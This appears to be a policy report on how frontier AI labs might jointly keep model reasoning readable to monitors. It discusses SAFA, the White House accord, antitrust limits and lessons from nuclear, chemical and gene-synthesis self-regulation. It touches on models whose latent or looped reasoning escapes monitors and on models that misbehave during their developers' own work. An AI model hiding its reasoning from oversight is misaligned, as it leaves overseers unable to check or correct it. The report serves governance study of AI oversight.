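The Forum had some reason to be cautious, because the research was young and a rigid rule could have blocked better safety methods. The norm on architecture also sensibly ends once interpretability catches up, though the Forum did not say who would judge that. The Forum could keep this flexibility and still ask more of developers. British listed companies, for example, either follow their corporate governance code or explain publicly why they have not. Under a similar rule, a developer could adopt a looped model but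 would have to publish the change in depth, the gain it expected and its reason for accepting the loss of readability.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body in an essay on 14 July 2026. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he wanted the United States to lead it and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. The essay, which the DeepMind Institute also carries, is about testing the capabilities of frontier models.

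Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

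The companies had first wanted the government involved. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

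SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, as the Commerce Department's AI centre already does. Some members thought the centre lacked the resources to test frontier models adequately.

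The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and before that a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Others under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not contacted everyone on the list. Barnes would bring experience of inspecting labs from the inside, but METR would then help set standards for its own work.

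None of SAFA's reported functions explicitly concerns readable reasoning. SAFA could still address it, most easily by turning the Forum's norms into specific practices, since all three companies belong to the Forum. Its auditors could also check architecture and training code if the companies gave them access. But if SAFA concentrated on dangerous capabilities, as Hassabis's essay does, it could certify a model as safe to release without checking whether anyone could follow the model's reasoning.

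SAFA's powers are also unclear. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out how it would enforce its rules. FINRA's power comes from the law. A firm that deals in securities with the American public generally has to join, FINRA can fine it or expel it from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Without similar legal backing, SAFA could take away a certificate but not stop a company from selling its model.

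One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to answer public worry. That warning fairly applies to SAFA, whose founders are the companies it would judge. A useful test will be whether its first rules include a requirement that at least one of those companies would find burdensome.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the news of SAFA, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord reaches further than SAFA because it includes Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed new regulation. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

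Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord consists of four voluntary steps. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings of internal and external auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories left open the possibility of making the steps law later.

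The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, each company would have to learn what the others' auditors had found, but under the reported terms the findings go to each company's own board.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still described the accord as nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

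| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is complying |

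Neither the reported steps of the accord nor the December commitments include readable reasoning. A company could add it to its roadmap or to the internal standards due in January. But each company will write its own, so one might require monitors to read all reasoning while another requires only that some monitor be running. The timetable also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

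The companies also have to hire auditors by the end of December, but SAFA, which is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit a lab, may not exist until early 2027. Unless the companies coordinate, they will have hired six auditors with six sets of instructions before anyone has agreed on a common test. They could easily improve on this by giving all six auditors the same few factual questions, such as how deep the company's deepest model is and whether any reward code had access to its reasoning.

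### Formal bodies and company-run bodies

A formal standards body would be more independent of the labs but much slower. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft each text and then vote on it. A standard passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years, so a standard begun when the position paper on monitorability came out in July 2025 would be due in the middle of 2028.

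Europe's standards bodies have also struggled to keep up. In 2023 the European Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, which gives the standard far more force than a Forum brief. But the request mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than the inner workings of frontier models.

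The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works faster and asks for public comment. It produced its voluntary framework for managing AI risk in about 18 months, from July 2021 to January 2023. The Forum published its norms on monitorability about six months after the position paper. Speed matters because OpenAI had a successor to Astra ready within weeks of the release.

| Body | Who decides | Typical time | Who can take part | What gives a standard force |
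|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | About three years | Experts whom national bodies choose | Contracts, buyers or laws that refer to it |
| CEN and CENELEC | European national bodies | Several years | Experts and recognised interest groups | A presumption of legal compliance, for some standards |
| NIST | A US government agency | One to two years | Anyone can comment | Buyers and agencies that adopt it |
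| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Months | Members and those they invite | Members' goodwill |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided | Months | Undecided | Undecided |

Government bodies also have problems with independence. The Commerce Department's AI centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in reports from September, and by November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there, who are supposed to work independently, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Labs that disagreed with the White House might then hesitate to give the centre their raw reasoning or architectures, and rivals might doubt its verdict on a company the president favoured.

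The two kinds of body could divide the work. A company-run group could write a depth calculation and a shared test within months, try them on real models and correct the mistakes. ISO and IEC let approved outside groups submit a finished specification for a vote. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard this way in 2021. For monitorability, the definition of depth is the best candidate for submission because it is mathematical and should change slowly, while test questions go out of date too quickly for a three-year process.

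### When a safety pact becomes an unlawful restraint

Each developer may decide on its own not to build looped models, but competition law applies if rivals agree not to build them. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

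A pact against latent reasoning would limit how companies could make their products cheaper or better. In the earlier example of the monitorability tax, the model that was easier to monitor needed 60% more computation, and customers would probably pay for some of the extra. A court could see the pact as an agreement among rivals to keep costs up.

The companies would reply that the pact made AI safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in a case where the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason agencies may not be able to weigh gains in safety against lost competition.

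A better argument developers can make for a common test is that it would help competition. Customers cannot see for themselves how readable a model's reasoning is, so a reliable certificate would let companies compete on readability. Courts can count that benefit under the rule of reason. It justifies a test or a label much more easily than a ban on an architecture, because a test or label would still let companies build what they liked and customers choose.

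Two cases against carmakers show how regulators treat agreements about technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American manufacturers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement among AI labs would hold back a technology that weakens oversight rather than one that protects the public, but it would take the same form, because rivals would again decide together which improvements none of them would offer.

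Rivals therefore face a trade-off between assurance and legal risk:

| Arrangement | Assurance for rivals | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results from a common test | Moderate | Low, because each company still decides what to build |
| Certify models under a voluntary standard open to all | Higher, especially if customers ask for the certificate | Fairly low with fair procedures |
| Promise one another not to use latent reasoning | High if an auditor can check it | High |
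| Refuse to do business with companies that break the promise | Highest | Highest, because it is a boycott |

A lawsuit has already raised the issue. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and the leaders of the other three responded in agreement the same day. They say a slowdown would reduce what customers get for their subscriptions.

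The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, because similar statements or behaviour are not enough on their own. With readable reasoning, a developer takes little legal risk by saying that it will not build looped models, but more by saying that it will hold back if its rivals do. A lab in an assurance game would want to make that conditional statement. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already published an essay saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

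### What US law protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the antitrust agencies pays only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of the usual triple damages. But the act covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, decisions by consensus and a right of appeal, and it does not protect the companies that take part in them. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders kept control, and even if it qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

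Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. Neither stops customers from suing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection.

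The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the previous administration's final weeks, and there has been no general guidance since. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket, and were still working on them in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the guidelines should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to specifically address AI safety and security.

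Some lawyers think this uncertainty already prevents useful work. A March 2026 article in Lawfare argued that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies. The International Center for Law & Economics points to the article's main example, the 2025 joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only publicly released models. If antitrust concerns explain that limit, they are blocking assurance where labs most need it, because secret internal models are the hardest to check. But commercial secrecy could explain it just as well. An independent evaluator who tells rivals only whether each internal model passed would reduce both the antitrust risk and the need to share secrets.

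### Calls for an exemption

The companies disagree about whether they need new protection. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the talks with Anthropic and Google did not need to wait for one, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. Amodei and Lehane may both be right if Amodei means an agreement to slow down and Lehane means common tests.

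In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would protect some joint work and concerns sharing information about risks from frontier models. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes an affirmative defence. A developer could still be sued but would win by showing that it had collaborated in good faith and only to address a covered AI-security risk. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill. Congress has already exempted some sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law.

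Schiff's office justifies the bill mainly as a response to Chinese companies that copy American models by training on their outputs. The bill could help labs share evidence that a model had hidden its reasoning to attack a computer system. A permanent pact to avoid an architecture is much further from the bill's purpose, and labs would be unwise to rely on the defence for one.

The Trump administration has been hostile to a broader antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while lobbying for regulation. He was giving his personal opinion, but he is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the White House accord. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that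 companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about joint safety work before deciding whether it was a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

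Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce asked in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. This seems about right for readable reasoning, since labs can probably agree on definitions, tests and disclosures without an exemption, and a business review letter would reduce their legal risk. If they want an architecture banned, they would do better to ask the government to do it, because a legal requirement does not depend on an agreement between competitors.

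### What EU law allows

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable and leave some competition in place. Labs that wanted to ban latent reasoning would therefore have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as a common test, would not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

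Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. An assurance scheme can keep compliance voluntary by offering a certificate. Companies would be free to ignore the standard, but any company that displayed the certificate would have to pass the test. According to a Law360 headline, the European antitrust chief believes competition itself reduces the risks of AI. Labs should therefore not expect the Commission to welcome a pact that limits competition.

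### Standards as a weapon against smaller rivals

Ferguson suspected that large AI companies want "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Established companies have tried to use a standards body against competitors before. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and the Supreme Court later upheld a plastics maker's damages award against one of the steel companies.

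Certification costs can exclude small rivals even when larger firms haven't conspired to do so. If certification cost $2 million, it would equal 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 10% for one with sales of $20 million. a16z (2026) told the antitrust agencies that small firms may give up lawful activities altogether when rules are unclear, because even a successful defence is expensive. a16z has a financial interest because it invests in start-ups, but its point about fixed costs is sound.

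Supporters of a standard can reply that it only needs to apply to the most capable models. SAFA's planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments and include them later if their models cross a capability threshold. This would spare small companies the cost. But the founders would also choose the threshold, and the excluded developers would have had no say in rules that might later bind them.

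Open developers may find it easier than the incumbents to comply with requirements for readable reasoning. Anyone can download an open model, calculate its depth and read its full reasoning, so its developer needs no embedded evaluator to vouch for it. Redwood Research, for example, calculated DeepSeek's depth without the company's help. Verification is expensive mainly because of secrecy, and the largest American labs keep the most secret.

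A cap on depth could hurt challengers more than incumbents. Latent feedback gave Wang and colleagues' small models better results for the same number of training tokens, and a company with few chips may need that kind of improvement to catch up. If incumbents banned it, they would keep their advantage from computing power. They could address this by giving smaller developers and outside scientists a real share of the votes on the cap, and by agreeing in advance what evidence would be enough to lift it.

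## Lessons from nuclear power, chemicals and gene synthesis

American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and companies that make DNA to order all tried to police a shared danger before AI labs began planning a standards body. Companies in each industry relied on their rivals to be careful, because one company's disaster could turn the public and the government against the rest. Each industry agreed on common practices and set up a private scheme to promote them, but the schemes had very different powers.

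| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Responsible Care, 1989 in the US | International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2009 |
| Cost to members | About $1 million a year per reactor in dues, plus repairs and staff time | Varied, because each company set its own targets | Screening every order, and some lost sales |
| Inspector | A team of about 20 people every two years | None at first, then outside certifiers from 2005 | A check on joining, with no retest required |
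| Sanction | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | No legal penalty |
| Measured result | Large gains in reliability and safety, but regulation changed too | Emissions fell no faster than at non-members | No measure of harm prevented |

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission called for strict regulation but also told the industry to police itself. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before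 the accident.

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 American reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of each inspection team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Each team spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and writing up its findings. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

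INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, 40% to 50% get a 2, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 means the problems are bad enough to shut the site down, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. The public never sees the grades. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them how every site did. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO names only the sites that got a 1.

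The executives can act on what they hear, for example by lending a struggling plant some of their own experts. The meetings also make them pay attention. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but was less sure about some of its coal-fired units. Secrecy makes it easier for plants to admit mistakes, and INPO shares the lessons with other plants without naming the site. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that some inspections lacked rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

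A bad grade also costs money. The plant owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers plant damage and decontamination. Its staff can see INPO's grades at least once a year, and sites with top grades pay lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No utility has tried this. AM Best, a credit rating agency, says NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. Federal rules require owners to carry insurance for making a damaged reactor safe, so a utility that lost its cover would struggle to keep operating.

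Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can also make plant owners pay for one another's accidents. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project set a premium of $4.785 million for the year and allowed NEIL to demand up to another $47.85 million, ten times the premium, if its losses were too high. NEIL has never used this power, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, but the possibility gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

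INPO itself is cheap by comparison. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor, which would be about 0.25% of revenue for a large reactor that sells $400 million of electricity a year. Utilities also lend it staff and pay for the improvements its inspectors recommend. INPO matches industry salaries so it can employ people who know as much as those they inspect.

#### Peer pressure and the regulator

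INPO's influence had limits. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running until the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut down in 1987. When the company proposed a plan for restarting the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

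More than two years of private pressure had failed to fix the plant. But INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC to act, and its criticism then helped force out the managers. INPO normally doesn't share its grades with the NRC, but the two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant. A chief executive who ignores INPO therefore risks intervention by the NRC, which can close the plant.

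#### How much INPO achieved

Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. The National Commission also found that there were fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner could keep a reactor running when it should be shut down, but the other two measures also improved.

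It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in concentrated industries almost every company usually joins such a scheme at the same time, leaving no similar companies outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and staff gained experience. From the late 1990s, many owners had to sell their power in competitive markets, which gave them a stronger reason to keep their reactors running.

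Critics thought the NRC was too weak to deserve much of the credit. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, INPO probably did more for safety in those years than one would guess from the NRC's formal powers. But Peach Bottom shows that INPO sometimes needed those powers. The evidence supports combining a private inspector with a public regulator, but it cannot show what either would have achieved alone.

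### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%.

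Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and might meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by 2000.

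#### What King and Lenox found

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. King and Lenox used the emissions that American plants have to report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

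Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began, and found that after 1990 non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two.

King and Lenox warned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more fully. They were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have cited real progress at its members' plants even if the programme had caused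 none of it.

They attribute the result to opportunism. A careless company can join to look like the careful ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once it is a member, it can adopt the code on paper without doing the work, which is known as moral hazard. Membership then works as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. A lab could use a weak monitorability label in the same way, displaying it while moving more of its models' reasoning out of the text.

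Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox had not adequately accounted for companies choosing whether to join. Their own study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used pressures on a company's other plants, such as strict air pollution rules, to help predict whether it would be a member. On average, they too found no reduction in pollution relative to the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis in their working paper, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%, which is more than the industry's usual yearly reduction.

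The programme does seem to have prevented accidents, and one estimate for the same years is that membership made them about two thirds less likely. An accident stops production and injures a company's own staff, so the company gains by preventing it even if nobody enforces the code, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. Labs might likewise follow a voluntary norm as long as readable reasoning helped them find faults in their own products, but neglect it where outsiders got most of the benefit.

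#### What outside certification changed

The chemical industry responded to criticism. In a reply to King and Lenox's research, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member had to get an outside certifier to check its management system.

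Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Both studies compared program members with non-members before and after certification was introduced.

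The American Chemistry Council reports that its members' worker safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. But the comparison does not adjust for differences in size or products, so it cannot show what the programme contributed.

The most likely explanation for the weak results is that the certifiers checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. A company can have well-documented procedures for managing pollution and still emit as much as before. An auditor who confirmed only that a lab had a policy on readable reasoning, someone responsible for it and a yearly review would have the same problem. The auditor would need to test the models or calculate their opaque serial depth, and a bad result would need to have consequences for the lab.

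#### Less blame without less pollution

Although Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, it may have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations changed in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible afterwards.

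The protection came mainly when the accident happened at a member's plant, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King think the programme worked by informing the public. Companies invited local people into their plants, responded faster when something went wrong and spent millions on advertising. People who already understood the risks may have been less alarmed by an accident. Many other things move share prices and the effects are small, but they remained when Barnett and King allowed for fading memories of Bhopal.

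A scheme like this could make the labs' problem worse. Shared blame is part of *h*, the harm that each abandonment of readable reasoning does to both labs. If a public relations campaign reduced that blame enough to lower *h* from 1 to 0.4, with *v* still at 2, *v* + *h* would fall from 3 to 2.4, just below a competitive gain, *g*, of 2.5. Each lab would then gain by abandoning readable reasoning even if the other kept it, which would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

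### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could try to order part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts.

Three years later, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them. Their founding statement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, says they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The companies acted before any disaster had happened, which makes the IGSC the closest of the three schemes to a pact on readable reasoning.

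#### Undercutting and coverage

Members pay for their own screening. They need software to check each order and experts to review the doubtful ones, and legitimate customers may have to wait. Suppose an order costs $100 to make and $4 to screen. Screening adds 4% to the cost, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver the same DNA to an honest customer sooner. If cheaper technology then cuts the cost of making the order to $20, the same $4 adds 20%. The temptation to stop screening therefore grows as DNA gets cheaper to make, even if the cost of screening stays the same.

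By 2022 the IGSC had 23 members, according to EBRC, but the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) still estimated their share of the market at 80%, which would leave about one order in five unscreened. The two estimates are rough and measure different things (capacity and sales), so they cannot show a precise trend, but they give no sign that recruiting 18 more companies closed the gap.

Screening 80% of gene synthesis orders probably removes much less than 80% of the danger, because a customer whom one company refuses can try another. An AI model that misbehaves during its developer's own work cannot switch to a lab with weaker monitoring in the same way, so each lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable reduces the risk from those models. A pact that covered most but not all frontier labs would therefore still be worth having, unless competition from the others destroyed it.

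#### Checking the screeners

To join the IGSC, a company has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that members were not required to take another test later. A member's screening could therefore get worse without the others noticing. A single test on joining would be even less useful for AI, since developers change their models every few months.

Even a single test is difficult to design. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype set of test sequences built by an IGSC working group. Four developers of screening tools ran sequences from three groups of controlled organisms through their systems to set a common baseline for accuracy. The work was hard partly because people disagree about which sequences count as dangerous. More than a decade after the IGSC agreed to screen, its members were still working out how to compare their results.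 Labs that want a common monitorability test should expect similar disagreements, and would do better to start work on the test before they need it.

#### Rules in 2026

Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. In February 2026 *Competitive Compliance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still described screening as voluntary. The IGSC's protocol closely resembles the US health department's guidance, which is also voluntary. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.

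A condition on research funding is weaker than a law that binds every seller, since private buyers could still buy from companies that don't screen. But it directly discourages companies from undercutting competitors by skipping screening, because they would lose their publicly funded customers. AEI argues for uniform standards, which would eliminate the price advantage of not screening. The IGSC shows that a few leading companies can start a safety practice on their own and keep it going for years, but not that they can bring in the rest of the market.

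### The conditions for self-regulation

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO and suggested that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". They must be outsiders so that they do not go easy on friends or use penalties against competitors, and informed so that companies cannot fool them. According to the certification studies, the outsiders must also measure the result that matters, and a bad result must have consequences.

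The table compares the three industries with AI labs on these and other conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Gene synthesis | AI labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 26 utilities, all members | About 1,500, of which 130 were members in 1990 | Five at first, 23 by 2022, with others outside | A handful at the frontier, with the Chinese developers outside the US accord |
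| Visible breaches | High for inspectors, low for the public | High for emissions, which plants had to report | Moderate, since outsiders can place test orders | Low for architectures and internal models |
| Shared blame | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker | Untested by a disaster | Partial |
| Insurer | Sees the grades and adjusts premiums | Not tied to the programme | None tied to membership | None with a comparable role |
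| Regulator | Can shut a plant | Enforces pollution law but not the codes | Mostly guidance | None with power over readable reasoning |
| Weak competition | Yes | No | No | No |

The only condition AI labs clearly meet is that there are few of them. Their chief executives could fit into one room, as those of INPO's members do, and six companies have signed the White House accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit informed outsiders, though both can redact what those outsiders publish.

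Outsiders can see less of what AI labs do than they could in any of the three industries. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care without its members' help only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no comparable duty to report opaque serial depth or monitorability, so a researcher comparing a pact's members with non-members would have to rely on figures the labs chose to publish.

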